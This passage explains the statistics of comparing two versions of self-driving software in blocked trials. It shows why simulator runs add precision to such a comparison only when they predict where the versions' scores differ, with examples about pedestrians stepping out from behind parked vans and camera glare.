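To compare versions A and B, the maker can apply the same formula to B's score minus A's score in each block. The maker needs pairs for both versions because the simulator's error may differ between them.

When comparing two versions, what matters is the correlation between real and simulated *differences*, which can be much lower than the correlation for either version alone. In the earlier example of blocking, the conditions of a block contributed a variance of 4 to each score and everything else contributed 1. Suppose the simulator reproduces the effect of the conditions exactly but nothing else. Its correlation with each version's scores is 0.89, so 100 pairs of real and simulated trials plus 900 further simulations would estimate B's average score about as precisely as 357 real trials. For the difference between A and B, the simulations would add no precision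 to the original 100 blocks, because the effect of the conditions has already cancelled within each block.

A simulator therefore adds to a blocked comparison only if it can predict in which situations the update makes a difference. That is plausible if B brakes earlier for people who step out from behind parked vans and the simulator reproduces those encounters well, but much less likely if the update changes how the camera software handles wet glare.

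*AnyRank*, published in October 2026, leaves replacing real trials with simulated ones to future work. The maker can still simulate both versions to find the situations where they differ most, then test both for real in those situations, in random order.
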